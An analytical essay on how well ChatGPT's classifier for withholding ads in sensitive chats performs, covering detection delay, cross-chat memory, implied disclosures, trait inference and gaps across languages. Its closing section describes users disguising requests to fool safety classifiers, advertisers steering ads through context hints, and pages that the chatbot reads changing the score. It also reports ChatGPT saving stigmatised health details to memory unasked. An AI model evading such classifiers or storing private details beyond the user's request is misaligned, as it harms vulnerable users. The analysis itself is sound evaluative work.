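*Detection delay* is the number of turns between the change of subject and the gate's response. If the gate blocks the ad at turn 19, the delay is zero. If it reacts only at turn 21, two sensitive turns go unprotected. If one reply in five carries an ad, about the rate the WIRED reporter saw in new chats, the chance of at least one misplaced ad in those two turns is 36%. For a gate that switches models, a two-turn delay means someone in distress gets two replies from the ordinary model.

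If errors are independent and the sensitive subject continues, the average delay is (1 − r)/r turns, where r is the recall per turn. The delay is about 0.1 turns at 90% recall and 2.3 turns at 30%, the recall that Chen and colleagues found in 8,000-word texts padded with chat. Correlated misses would leave some chats unprotected throughout.

Classifiers with similar recall can differ greatly in how quickly they react. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) tested two small classifiers on 500 artificial conversations that build up over five turns from an academic question to an openly malicious request. One classifier eventually flagged all of them and the other flagged 96%, but the first typically reacted at turn 2 and the second at turn 5. In 71% of the conversations, the second flagged nothing until the final, explicit request. The conversations followed fixed templates, which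 made the early signs unusually easy to learn, and the paper includes this caveat about the first classifier's perfect score.

Llama Guard 4, a well-known classifier, did far worse on less regular conversations. In *PsychoPass* (2026), it detected about a tenth of hostile conversations from their first three turns and only about a quarter from their first six.

Tests of detection delay must be designed carefully, because a conversation's length can reveal whether it is harmful. In *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026) point out that in one existing dataset every harmful conversation has three user turns and every harmless one has a single turn. A program that only counted turns would get a perfect score. They instead built a set of eight-turn conversations, pairing each harmful one with a harmless one on the same topic. They also propose reporting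 the number of turns to detection alongside the usual accuracy figures.

Their system scores the whole session, partly by adding up the details revealed so far, because details that are harmless separately can be sensitive together. This is appealing for a feature gate, since people often reveal an illness bit by bit. But adding up details sometimes gave harmless chats about Marie Curie and Alan Turing higher scores than harmful ones about invented private individuals, because the harmless chats contained more recognisable names and places.

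Mishra and colleagues also tested classifiers on 972 conversations with three user turns each, drawn from human-written attacks and real harmless chats. They measured how often a classifier gives a harmful conversation a higher score than a harmless one, which guessing would do 50% of the time. Llama Guard 3 scored about 70%, their own system 92%, and Qwen3Guard, which reads the full transcript, 99.7%. So some classifiers can follow a short conversation very well, at least when the target is a harmful request, but this test included no conversations close to 40 turns long.

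Delay is hardest to measure when the subject changes gradually. The woman might have asked at turn 15 for a hotel nearer the airport, mentioned at turn 17 that her father had been "a bit off", and reported the biopsy at turn 19. One labeller could measure the delay from turn 17 and another from turn 19, so a gate that switched at turn 19 would have a delay of two turns or none. Anyone who publishes a figure for delay needs to say how they chose the starting point.

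### What a disclosure does in the next chat

None of the designs so far keeps the diagnosis after the chat ends. A week later, the woman opens a new chat and asks for a comfortable chair for someone who sits all day. The new chat doesn't mention illness, so a gate that uses only that chat allows an ad, which is the correct decision given the information available.

The rest of ChatGPT may have more information to use. Memories and past chats can inform personalised ads, and OpenAI's help page says the current chat can too, "including personalized model responses". If ChatGPT uses its memory of the father's cancer to recommend a chair suited to someone having chemotherapy, its reply brings the illness into the new chat, where the ad system can read it. A gate that also reads replies would at least have a chance to block the ad. If ChatGPT uses the memory without mentioning it and just recommends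 a reclining chair, the new chat contains no sign of the illness for the gate to detect.

Users can turn off personalised ads with the main switch, and a separate switch controls whether past chats and memory are used for them. Deleting the data that OpenAI keeps for ads clears a user's ad history and inferred topics, but not her chats. Last week's conversation could presumably still influence the ads she sees unless she also turns off the second switch.

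ChatGPT can now carry caution from one chat to the next, but for emergencies and not for ads. In August 2025, OpenAI said it wanted ChatGPT to respond appropriately if someone expressed suicidal intent in one chat and later started another. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes the resulting feature, called safety summaries. A specially trained model writes short factual notes about earlier signs of danger, and ChatGPT uses them only when there is a serious safety concern. ChatGPT keeps the notes for a limited time, but OpenAI does not say how long.

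In OpenAI's tests across several chats, safe responses improved by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 52% in cases of harm to others. Within long single chats, the gains from the wider update were 50% and 16% respectively. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates, so the remaining failure rate is unknown. Over more than 4,000 evaluations, the notes scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy, so some evidently contained mistakes. A mistake in a note can affect every later chat that uses it, whereas a classifier's error on one message may be gone by the next turn.

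The notes cover only self-harm and harm to others, so a father's cancer would not produce one. OpenAI could extend them to ads and keep ads paused for weeks after a diagnosis or a death. But it would then have to store the fact that this user's father is seriously ill, which is the kind of detail it has said ChatGPT should avoid remembering unless the user asks.

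## Can a classifier recognise what a user reveals without saying it?

The woman planning a holiday in Croatia wrote that her father had pancreatic cancer, so the classifier could detect a stated diagnosis. Many people are less direct. She could have pasted in a letter from the hospital and asked for a translation, or asked only which wards allow overnight visitors. Messages like these can contain an *implicit disclosure*, which is personal information that a reader can infer although the user doesn't state it. A classifier can miss an implicit disclosure even if it processes the whole chat.

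### Four kinds of implicit disclosure

Some users deliberately choose another word for what they mean. *VEILED-SH* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2026), a test of how AI systems respond to indirect distress, uses examples collected from mental health practitioners in Singapore. Young people there may write "sewer slide" for suicide or "barcode" for self-harm scars. A company can add a known euphemism to a word list or to the training data, but new ones keep appearing, and most people who type "barcode" are using the word literally.

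Other users mention a fact that suggests a condition. *InferPriv* (2026), which tests whether AI assistants leak private details, lists many such clues. A traveller who needs a mini-fridge for temperature-sensitive medication may have type 1 diabetes, and one who avoids garlic, onion and rye may have irritable bowel syndrome. The name of a medicine can be a more specific clue, since someone who asks whether they can drink while taking Lexapro, an antidepressant, is probably being treated for depression or anxiety. A question about parking near a cancer clinic is more ambiguous, because the user could be a patient, a relative or a nurse.

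Users can also reveal something personal while asking for help with another task. Suppose a user pastes in a household budget and asks why column F doesn't add up, and two of the rows are "fertility clinic" and "rent arrears". A classifier that is given only the typed question will classify it as a request about arithmetic. The rows name the sensitive topics explicitly, but the user hasn't said that the budget is theirs, and an accountant might paste in the same spreadsheet for a client.

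Finally, some facts reveal little until a reader combines them. Kaleva, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI*, give the example of remarks about menstrual cycles and symptoms, which can together reveal a pregnancy. Suppose 2% of the people planning trips with a chatbot are pregnant. One user asks for an aisle seat, later for alcohol-free drinks, and later still for a restaurant that serves only pasteurised cheese. Each clue changes the odds of pregnancy as follows:

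new odds = old odds × (share of pregnant users who would ask / share of other users who would ask)

With invented but plausible shares, the probability builds up like this:

| Request | Pregnant users who would ask | Other users who would ask | Probability of pregnancy so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aisle seat | 60% | 40% | 3% |
| Alcohol-free drinks | 90% | 15% | 16% |
| Only pasteurised cheese | 50% | 1% | 90% |

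A gate that used only the last message would estimate the probability at about 50%, while one that used all three requests would estimate it at 90%. The calculation assumes that, within each group, asking for one thing makes a user no more likely to ask for another. In practice, cautious eaters might make several of these requests, so 90% is probably too high. The same clue can also suggest more than one trait. *InferPriv* lists non-alcoholic drinks as a sign of both pregnancy and being Muslim.

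OpenAI's ad policy depends partly on whether a user *discloses* a sensitive personal situation. Labellers could reasonably disagree about whether a request for a mini-fridge counts as disclosure.

### How often do people disclose this way?

Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues (2024) made the first detailed count of personal disclosures to chatbots in *Trust No Bot*. They ran a commercial detector for personal identifiers, such as names and email addresses, on 5,000 English conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chats with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The detector found identifiers in 48% of translation requests and 16% of code-editing requests. Almost 15% of conversations touched on a sensitive topic, such as drug use or sexual preferences, that such detectors aren't designed to find.

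These figures show that the task a user requests is a poor predictor of what the text contains. They are less reliable for estimating how often a feature gate should act, because a colleague's name in a letter is personal but rarely sensitive. WildChat also offered free access through a third party, which may have attracted users who wanted to keep certain conversations off their own accounts.

Newer studies use complete ChatGPT histories that people donated. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) reports personal data in 35% of conversations and 22% of turns. The share of turns rose above 35% when people treated ChatGPT as a companion. In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) found personal information in 34.5% of 1.24 million messages from users in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. Much of it was about jobs, education and everyday habits.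 Physical and mental health together made up about 5% of the flagged messages, or 1.8% of all messages. Adding the category for mood and personality raises that to nearly 6%.

Zaman and Hoque (2026) used donations from the same users in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*. They counted whole conversations and found personal health information in 21% of them. Their broad definition included users giving their age to get a workout plan, and only 3.6% of conversations reached the top two of five privacy risk levels. About 3,300 conversations, or 1.8% of the total, named a particular hospital, clinic or doctor. This is the closest any of these studies comes to counting facts that imply a condition.

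None of these counts separates what users stated from what they implied. Zaman and Hoque describe the health disclosures they counted as explicit, so implicit ones would add to their total. Counting implicit disclosures accurately would require knowing the truth about each user. A labeller who reads about the mini-fridge can guess that the user has diabetes but can't confirm it from the chat log.

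### How well do models infer what users leave out?

In 2023, Staab and colleagues showed that language models could infer traits such as location, age and income from people's posts on Reddit. They gave a model the text and asked for its best guesses, and researchers have since applied this method to chatbot conversations.

Zaman and Garimella removed every message in which a user directly stated a trait such as age, gender or religion. They then asked Llama 3.3, an open model, to infer 1,057 users' country, gender and age group from the remaining messages. It named the right country for about 81% of them, compared with 43% for always answering "India". The improvement was smaller for gender, with about 76% correct compared with 66% for always answering "male". When the model got the country or gender right, it had usually settled on the answer within about the first 5% of the user's messages.

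The model's mistakes followed stereotypes. It classified 165 of 360 women as men, often because they had asked about programming or finance, and it put none of the 59 users aged 45 or over in the right age group. A gate that relied on similar associations would protect some people better than others. For example, if it inferred pregnancy partly from signs that the user was a woman, it might miss a pregnant software engineer.

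*Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (Wang, Keedy and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed test for health. The researchers took 240 profiles from a US health survey and had one language model play each person in a chat about their mental health. They told this model to treat personal details as private and to deflect questions that felt too sensitive. Another model then read each chat and tried to infer 21 traits. It offered guesses for about nine traits per chat, and its first guess for a trait was right 76.5% of the time. It inferred mental health conditions in 234 of the 240 chats and was right in 95% of those.

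The 76.5% is similar to precision because it covers only the traits for which the model made a guess. The model recovered about a third of the whole profile. Longer chats revealed only slightly more than short ones, so a gate's designers can't assume that a brief conversation is safe.

The simulated users also made the task easier than real users would. The model found evidence about mental health conditions in 97.5% of the simulated chats, but in only 57.5% of a set of real counselling transcripts. Because every chat was about mental health, the test can't show how often a model would wrongly infer depression in someone who is just tired of their job.

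These studies show that a large model can often infer what a user has left unsaid when a researcher asks it to. A gate's task is harder because it must do this on every turn, with little compute, and without knowing which trait to look for.

### Stated and implied risk side by side

Research on suicide risk comes closest to comparing open and implied disclosures on the same system. In *InvisibleBench*, Madad (2025) tested four chatbots on 17 scenarios about people caring for a relative. In some scenarios the user signals a crisis openly ("I want to die"), while in others the user only hints at it ("I don't know how much longer I can keep doing this").

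In *Beyond the Flag*, Krishnan, Ahn and Kim (2026) tested moderation tools on 516 posts from a Reddit forum about suicide. A psychiatrist had sorted the posts into four levels of severity, from general mentions of suicide to actual or imminent attempts. The second level, passive ideation, covers posts by people who wish they didn't exist but have no plan.

Verily's crisis filter, described earlier, missed nine of 900 simulated crisis messages. Of the 900, 91% stated the risk outright, which leaves about 81 that didn't. Even if all nine misses were among those 81, the filter would have caught about 89% of the implied cases.

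| Test | Measure | Stated or severe | Implied or milder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Madad | Crises that the chatbots recognised | 36.9% | 13.8% |
| Verily's filter | Recall | About 99% or more | About 89% or more |
| Krishnan and colleagues | F1 score of OpenAI's moderation model | About 0.7 (attempts) | 0.15 (passive ideation) |

The chatbots in Madad's study were more than two and a half times as likely to recognise an open crisis as a masked one. This gap is more informative than the exact rates, which come from only 68 conversations with 2025 models, scored by another language model. Madad also works for a company that makes AI for caregivers. Verily's filter did much better, which suggests a purpose-built classifier can learn to recognise implied risk, at least in short simulated messages.

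The third row looks the worst but matters least for an ad gate. OpenAI's moderation model tended to put posts in the most severe category, so many of its errors on passive ideation overstated the risk rather than missing it. A gate would have blocked the ad at either severity. These errors would matter more in a product that called emergency services for severe cases and offered a sympathetic reply for mild ones.

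Krishnan and colleagues also found a fairly easy improvement. A psychiatrist wrote a prompt that defined each level and named the distinctions a clinician looks for, such as whether the person has a plan. Language models given this prompt reached an average F1 of 0.56 across the four levels, compared with 0.40 for the best moderation tool. This is encouraging for gates that apply a written policy, because a company could describe implied disclosures in the policy.

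Implied meaning is harder to recognise in images. *FigSIM* (2026) reports how often three moderation models flagged memes about suicide as self-harm. OpenAI's model flagged 47.5% of the memes that expressed suicidal thoughts and 14.3% of those that annotators rated as showing no suicidal severity. Microsoft's model flagged more of both groups, at 61.9% and 30.4%. Llama Guard barely distinguished between them, at 38.6% and 30.4%.

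Some research that seems to measure detection actually measures how suitably chatbots reply. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Identify Implicit Suicidal Ideation?*, gave eight chatbots 1,308 texts that hinted at suicidal thoughts. The share of suitable replies ranged from 36% to 86%, but these figures don't measure recall. When the researchers added a warning that the person had been expressing existential concerns, only two of the eight models gave more suitable replies. If failure to notice had been the main problem, the warning should have helped most of them.

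A cascade of a small and a larger model may be especially prone to missing implied disclosures. *Two-Stage Voting for Robust and Efficient Suicide Risk Detection on Social Media* (2025) describes one in which a small classifier labels about 68% of posts and sends the ambiguous ones to a larger model. This works if the small classifier assigns low confidence to implied cases. But it could also assign high confidence to the wrong label, for example by classifying a message as only about a budget when it implies something more, and the message would then never reach the larger model.

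People find these cases hard too. Tan and colleagues asked three clinicians and three peer-support workers to label 30 indirect messages for the user's intent, their reason for writing and the best kind of response. On average, two clinicians shared 55% of the labels that either had chosen, and two peer-support workers shared 51%. Part of this disagreement was about how to respond rather than what the user meant, but a company that trains a gate on implied disclosures should still expect noisier labels than for explicit ones.

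All of these tests are about suicide, for which researchers have good scales and plenty of text. Recall on an implied pregnancy, debt or chronic illness could be quite different.

### What a miss can mean for the user

In *Fake Friends and Sponsored Ads*, Erickson (2025) imagines a user who tells ChatGPT that they lack motivation and feel worthless and despairing, then asks how to feel better. If the user never mentions depression, a classifier has to infer it from the symptoms. Erickson shows four ads that could follow. One is a mattress banner. The other three appear within ChatGPT's own advice, which recommends a Pepsi in one, Lexapro in another, and Grey Goose vodka as a quick boost in the third.

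Erickson wrote prompts to produce these replies, so they aren't evidence that ChatGPT behaves this way. But they show the harm from a miss depends heavily on which ad the user sees. The mattress ad is probably harmless, even to someone who is depressed. The Lexapro ad looks like medical advice, and the vodka could make the user's condition worse.

ChatGPT's real ads appear separately from the answer, so an ad shown after a miss would look more like the mattress banner than the disguised recommendations. The product could still be bad for that user. Participants in a workshop described in *Queering the Audits* (Pranav, Valentine and colleagues, 2026) worried about casino ads reaching people who had disclosed gambling problems. Such a disclosure should block the ad, but it could also make the ad seem relevant.

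### Does a gate have to pry in order to protect?

Suppose a woman who has just had a miscarriage asks a chatbot when she can go back to running and whether a shop will refund an unopened pram. To keep ads for baby clothes out of that chat, the classifier has to infer that she has lost a pregnancy, which she chose not to mention and may not have told her family about yet.

Kaleva and colleagues interviewed 18 people in the United States who had asked chatbots about sexual and reproductive health. Most accepted the privacy risks in exchange for useful answers, but they were more worried about questions on abortion, which is illegal in some states. In those states, a stored note that a user was probably pregnant in March and probably not in April could be dangerous, even if the company made it only to suppress ads.

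The gate could act only on what users state. This would make it less intrusive, but it would fail people who find their situation hardest to talk about. It would also remove only the inference that works in the user's favour, because the rest of the product could still make inferences. If the language model that helps select ChatGPT's ads treats baby clothes as relevant to the chat about running and a pram, it has used the pregnancy to choose an ad, even if no part of the system labels her as pregnant.

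A better answer is that the gate can make the inference, use it once and discard it, which works well for a single ad. The gate doesn't need to identify the condition, since a score of 0.83 for "something sensitive" is enough to leave the ad space empty. The system can then delete the score, so a wrong guess can't affect later chats. The missing ad reveals little, because most replies have no ad.

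A hold rule makes this slightly harder, because the gate has to store something until the hold expires. It could store a ten-turn countdown without recording the reason. But if ads stayed paused for weeks, the setting alone would suggest that something serious had happened.

Deleting the score after one use avoids creating a new record, but it leaves the conversation in place. Zaman and Garimella's results suggest that anyone with access to the chat could make much the same inference again, even if the user's direct statements were removed. Deleting the score also makes the gate harder to check, since engineers can't review decisions they haven't kept.

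The larger practical problem is that another part of the product may save what the gate discards. Zaman and Hoque examined 7,051 entries that ChatGPT had saved to memory for 766 users up to February 2026. By their count, fewer than 5% followed a request to remember something. Health information appeared in 41% of entries. Much of it was mild, such as an age given for fitness advice, but 135 entries recorded a stigmatised matter such as mental illness, reproductive health or drug use. If users requested those entries as rarely as the rest, ChatGPT saved about 129 of them without being asked, although OpenAI had said it was steering ChatGPT away from doing so.

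This is rare evidence from a live feature, but it doesn't give a miss rate, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how many sensitive details ChatGPT correctly left out. It also covers an older version of memory, which OpenAI has since replaced. The entries do show that storing an inference can make it more definite. In some cases, a question about a passing symptom became a note that the user had an ongoing condition.

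## How much worse are the classifiers in languages other than English?

Most of the tests described so far used English text, but ChatGPT now shows ads in dozens of countries, many of them in Europe. A classifier can have good overall recall and still fail many of the people who use it there. Suppose 60% of sensitive chats are in English, where the classifier catches 90% of them, and 40% are in other languages, where it catches 70%:

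0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 70% = 82%

Suppose 60% of sensitive chats are in English, and a classifier misses 10% of those and 30% of the sensitive chats in other languages. The company could truthfully report an overall recall of 82%, even though two-thirds of the missed chats would be in languages other than English. A language that accounts for few of the sensitive chats barely affects the average. If Bengali made up 1% of them and recall in Bengali fell from 70% to 20%, overall recall would drop by only half a percentage point.

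The 70% figure is invented. No chatbot company has published recall by language for a feature gate, so the evidence comes from classifiers that detect harmful requests, personal data or signs of mental illness.

### Why the language makes a difference

The simplest cause is a shortage of labelled text. *Large Language Models for Mental Health Prediction*, a review of 201 papers from 2019 to 2024, found that 76% used English data. Only seven papers used Arabic and four used Thai. Another review, *Computational methods for the identification of suicidal ideation*, found the same bias towards English. A developer training a classifier to recognise depression in Thai therefore has few examples to use.

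Classifiers built on language models also split text into tokens before processing it. If the software that splits the text was trained mostly on English, it may keep "funeral" whole but break the Bengali word for it into fragments that mean little on their own. The Bengali text then takes up more tokens, so a classifier that reads a fixed number of them covers less of the conversation. Keyword lists have a related problem in Arabic, where "and her cancer" is a single written word, so a filter that looks for "cancer" as a separate word will miss it.

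Many people also don't write their language in its standard form. Bengali speakers often type in Latin letters and mix in English words. "Abbu mara gechen" means "Dad has died", but another writer might spell the last word "gesen" or "gechhen". A classifier trained on Bengali script may not have seen any of these spellings. *Safety Alignment Illusion* (2026) describes the same difficulty with Hinglish, a mix of Hindi and English that has no standard spelling and little text to train on.

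Developers may not notice these problems if they test on translations. *PolyGuard* (Kumar, Jain and colleagues, 2025) introduced a widely used test and a family of classifiers for 17 languages. GPT-4o translated the test from English, so it covers situations English speakers wrote about, in standard spelling. A version of the classifier trained only on translations had an F1 score of 85% on this test, while a version trained only on natural conversations scored 65%. On a group of other multilingual tests, both scored about 75%. Much of the 20-point difference arose because the translated training data came from the same English collection as the test. A high score on translated text is therefore weak evidence of how a classifier will handle real users.

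Cultural differences are the hardest cause to measure. People disagree about what is private, and taboos affect how openly they mention a suicide or a miscarriage. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) compared literal translations of harmful prompts with versions adapted to the local culture. Language models represented the two versions similarly, but neither representation was closely connected to how they represented harm in English. Language was therefore an obstacle for these models even without cultural adaptation.

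Chatbots don't always do better in English, however. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested how often 61 chatbot configurations refused harmful requests in ten languages, and 22 of them did worst in English. Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in how much harder particular prompts were in other languages, although a few serious mistranslations had large effects. These results are about whether a chatbot refuses a request, which is a different task from classifying it.

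### How large is the gap?

Kumar and colleagues also tested other companies' classifiers. The table gives F1 scores on two sets of harmful requests. The first is in English and nine other languages, including Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. The second contains English requests and versions of them that mix several languages in one message.

| Classifier | English | Nine other languages | English | Mixed languages |
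|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation model | 83% | 67% | 83% | 74% |
| Google's moderation service | 83% | 81% | 83% | 82% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 80% | 78% | 80% | 80% |
| MD-Judge | 91% | 38% | 91% | 50% |
| PolyGuard, 7 billion parameters | 94% | 86% | 94% | 89% |

MD-Judge is one of the two best classifiers in English and by far the worst in other languages, so a company that looked only at English results could choose very badly. The size of the drop also depends heavily on the dataset. OpenAI's model lost only 6 points outside English on one dataset but 36 on another, where its score fell from 58% to 22%. These are 2025 results, and newer versions may do better.

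The gap may be wider in languages with very little training text. *UbuntuGuard* (2026), a benchmark for African languages, found that the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model scored 97% in English. It calls such English scores a "deceptive ceiling" because they didn't carry over to low-resource languages.

*BanglaShield* (Kabir, Tariquzzaman and colleagues, 2026) tested the same 2,049 prompts in Bengali script, in Latin letters and in Bengali mixed with English, Hindi or Urdu. Six language models labelled every version. On average, they labelled 47% of the unsafe prompts as safe in Bengali script, 49% in mixed text and 63% in Latin letters. Command A+ missed 49% in Bengali script and 88% in Latin letters, while Gemma 4 hardly changed. Two of the three dedicated safety classifiers tested also missed more unsafe prompts in Latin letters than in Bengali script. PolyGuard, for example, missed 60%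 rather than 33%. Llama Guard 3 missed slightly fewer in Latin letters, 52% compared with 57% in Bengali script.

Each prompt kept the same meaning, so the rise from 47% to 63% must come from how the prompts were written. The 47% is harder to interpret, because the researchers did not test the prompts in English, where the models might also have missed many of them. Software produced the Latin-letter and mixed versions, partly by swapping individual words. Real users follow the grammar of both languages when they mix them, but they spell less consistently than software, so their messages could be easier or harder to classify.

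A test in Ukrainian found no such decline. Tuzhykov (2026), in *SITO*, sent 2,332 messages about fraud, bullying, gambling and romance scams to Tuteliq Detect, a commercial safety service. The service caught 89% of the harmful messages in English and 93% of those written originally in Ukrainian. It also caught 98% of those in Ukrainian written in Latin letters and 98% of those in Surzhyk, a mix of Ukrainian and Russian, although each of these two groups had fewer than 100 messages. A software company commissioned the study, and language models wrote all the messages. The service caught only 68% of harmful messages from a model that had written little of the test, so real messages may be harder to catch. The study is still good evidence that classifiers don't have to perform worse in languages other than English.

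### Do misses or false alarms grow more?

A gap in F1 could come from more misses, more false alarms or both, and these would affect a feature gate's users very differently. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) reports both kinds of error for a small open classifier trained on synthetic data in 46 languages. *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* (de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2026) reports recall by language for a model that finds names, addresses, account numbers and similar details so that software can remove them.

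| Classifier and language | Misses, English | Misses, other | False alarms, English | False alarms, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaloGuard, Indian languages | 0.3% | 5.8% | 22.1% | 68.5% |
| HaloGuard, Southeast Asian languages | 0.3% | 8.7% | 22.1% | 62.7% |
| HaloGuard, European and Semitic languages | 0.3% | 1.0% | 22.1% | 16.2% |
| Tuteliq Detect, original Ukrainian | 11.4% | 7.4% | 1.3% | 4.3% |
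| OpenAI Privacy Filter, 11 languages | 4.4% | 18% to 29% | Not reported | Not reported |
| Six language models, Bengali script | Not tested | 47.0% | Not tested | 0.8% |

There is no general rule. The six language models seem to pass Bengali text when they fail to recognise a problem in it, while HaloGuard tends to flag text in Indian languages whether or not anything is wrong. *HaloGuard 1.0* attributes this to a shortage of harmful examples in the Indian and Southeast Asian training data. That can't be the whole explanation, because harmful examples made up an even smaller share of the Chinese, Japanese and Korean training data, and false alarms in those languages stayed close to the English rate. A version of HaloGuard five times as large still flagged 61% of safe prompts in Indian languages.

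The 0.8% false alarm rate for Bengali is probably optimistic. More than four in five of the safe prompts were customer support requests that the researchers had made from product reviews using fixed templates. A model can easily tell a complaint about a late parcel from a request for help with a crime, but separating a chat about a funeral from one about a wedding would be much harder.

An ad gate that behaved like HaloGuard would withhold ads from about two-thirds of ordinary chats in Hindi. The company would have a reason to raise the threshold for Hindi, which would increase misses. A gate that switched models at the same rate would be much worse, because most Hindi speakers would keep getting a different model for no good reason.

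### Tests on health and distress

Tests on personal subjects better match what these classifiers do, but few of them cover several languages. *EMPATH* (2026), which tests emotional-support chatbots, notes that the largest published benchmark in its field contains only single exchanges in English.

In *Large Language Models for Mental Health*, Raihan, Puspo and colleagues (2026) tested how well seven language models detected depression or suicidal thoughts in eight collections of posts in Arabic, Bengali, Portuguese, Russian, Spanish and Thai. When told to reason step by step, GPT-4o had F1 scores from 84% in Spanish to 95% on one of the Arabic collections. Ministral, a small open model, scored between 21% and 51% with the same method. The study included no English collection, so it doesn't show how much worse the models do in other languages than in English. The choice of model made far more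 difference than the choice of language, which matters for gates that rely on small models.

Small models also seem more sensitive to language in medical text. *Evaluating large language models for diagnostic reasoning from unstructured clinical narratives* tested two models on descriptions of epilepsy symptoms. When researchers switched both the descriptions and the instructions from English to French, Spanish or Chinese, GPT-4's performance fell by 1.4%, which could be chance, while the performance of Mixtral, an open model, fell by 8%. In *Large language models approach clinician performance in ESC cardiovascular risk stratification*, models picked out risk factors for heart disease almost perfectly in both Portuguese and English, with F1 scores above 95%. The clinical cases in that study were short and named the risk factors, so the task was much easier than recognising that someone is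 grieving.

*REDACT* (Vats, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing the categories that companies treat as sensitive. It covers 25 languages and groups the most sensitive details separately, including health, religion, sexual orientation and political party. Presidio, a largely rule-based Microsoft tool, detected 7% of these details. GPT-4.1 detected 74% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 detected 77%, and these two models did best in all 25 languages. A language model wrote the test texts and may have stated religion or illness more plainly than people do.

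### Which remedies work?

Developers can translate a message into English before classifying it, train a classifier on more text in the user's language, or give the job to a large multilingual model. Each has produced a big improvement in at least one test:

| Remedy | What the test measured | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translating first | High-risk calls found, Arabic helpline | 12 of 18 | 16 of 18 |
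| Training on the language | Unsafe prompts missed, Bengali in Latin letters | 49.1% | 0.4% |
| Large model instead of rules | Most sensitive details found, 25 languages | 7% | 77% |

In *Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls*, Ma, El Hachem and colleagues (2026) trained models on transcripts from Lebanon's national suicide prevention line, both in the original Arabic and in English translation. The best English model found four more of the 18 high-risk calls in the test than the best Arabic model. That is a small number of calls, and the two results came from different underlying models, so translation may not explain the whole difference. The translations of 29 of the 438 transcripts were also incomplete or garbled. The researchers left those calls out, but a live classifier would need a way to handle them.

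Translation can also lose information. Raihan and colleagues translated their posts into English and back, and GPT-4o's F1 score fell by 7 points on each of the eight collections. A gate would translate only once and should lose less. In the epilepsy study, Mixtral's loss shrank from 8% to 2.4% when researchers gave the instructions in English but left the symptoms in the patient's language. To save the cost of translation, a company using a smaller model could likewise keep its written policy in English and leave the user's message untranslated.

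Training a classifier on the language itself produced the most impressive result, but also the least trustworthy one. Kabir and colleagues trained a classifier with only 237 million parameters on 7,172 Bengali prompts, each in all three forms. It missed 1% or less of the unsafe prompts in every form, while the best of the six large models missed 49% in Latin letters. However, the training prompts came from the same sources as the test prompts, including the templated customer requests. The classifier could partly have learned to recognise a prompt's source instead of its meaning, and it would probably do less well on real chats.

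Synthetic training data is hard to check in languages that developers' tools handle badly. HaloGuard's developers used a language model to verify that translations of harmful requests had kept their meaning. In a trial with Amharic, the verifier rejected 29 of 30 translations that a manual review found accurate, so the developers turned the check off for Amharic, Hausa and Yoruba. Adding conversations from real users to PolyGuard's translated training data helped only slightly, raising the 7-billion-parameter version's average recall on one group of tests from 80% to 81%.

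Using a large model as the judge is the easiest remedy to adopt, since it needs no new training data. This did very well in the tests by Vats and colleagues and by Raihan and colleagues, but Llama 4 Maverick missed half of the unsafe prompts in Bengali script despite having 400 billion parameters. In a cascade, the small first classifier might also confidently pass "Abbu mara gechen" as ordinary, so the large model would never check it. A company could avoid this by sending every message in a language the small classifier handles poorly straight to the large model, but it would pay more for those users.

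### What this means for ads in Europe

The evidence is fairly reassuring for the most widely spoken languages of western Europe. HaloGuard missed only 1% of harmful prompts in its group of European and Semitic languages. De Bourcy and colleagues report that, on one test, OpenAI's Privacy Filter found 94% to 97% of personal details in Dutch, French, German, Italian and Spanish, about the same as in English. A classifier that switches ads on and off might therefore work nearly as well in German as in English.

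Other Europeans have less reason for confidence. *PL-Guard* (2025), a safety benchmark for Polish, describes significant gaps for languages with a moderate amount of training text. On another of OpenAI's tests, the Privacy Filter found 96% of details in English but 76% in Portuguese and 72% in Turkish and Arabic. Millions of people in Europe speak these languages, and many mix them with the language of the country they live in. Ads in most of Europe depend on the current conversation and not on past chats, so if a classifier misunderstands that conversation, there is little else to correct the mistake.

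The Privacy Filter's results show that OpenAI can measure a classifier's performance by language and is willing to publish it. They can't substitute for results from the ad gate, because the filter detects names and numbers and would not flag a sentence about a dead parent. One figure per language may also not be enough, since the filter's recall in Portuguese was 76% on short sentences that indicated what kind of detail would follow, but 93% on a different set of synthetic texts.

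## Can misleading framing fool the classifier, and who would want to?

Some people have a reason to confuse a classifier on purpose, unlike someone who simply mixes Bengali and English. What they want depends on the feature.

### Who gains from a wrong score?

The strongest motive for disguising a request is to keep access to a tool or a more capable model that the user would otherwise lose. Many users with this motive are harmless, such as a security engineer tired of getting the weaker model, but a few are not.

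A user could invent a bereavement to stop ads, but would gain little because Temporary Chats and the more expensive plans already have no ads. ChatGPT might also save the invented death to its memory.

Advertisers have more to gain. Deda reports that their context hints help match ads to conversations but are not exact rules. A lender could write a hint describing people who have fallen behind on their rent. The hint shouldn't change the sensitivity score, but it could make the lender's ad more likely to appear when the classifier fails to flag such a chat as sensitive. The missed chats would then show some of the most harmful ads instead of a random selection. This targeting would be imprecise, since about one ad in seven was off-topic in Deda's test. OpenAI also forbids advertisers from circumventing its policies, and hints are much easier to inspect than private chats.

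A web page or file that the chatbot reads can change the score too. Someone could write the text for that purpose, but accidents are probably more common. For example, a user might ask for a summary of a restaurant review from a page that also reports a fatal crash.

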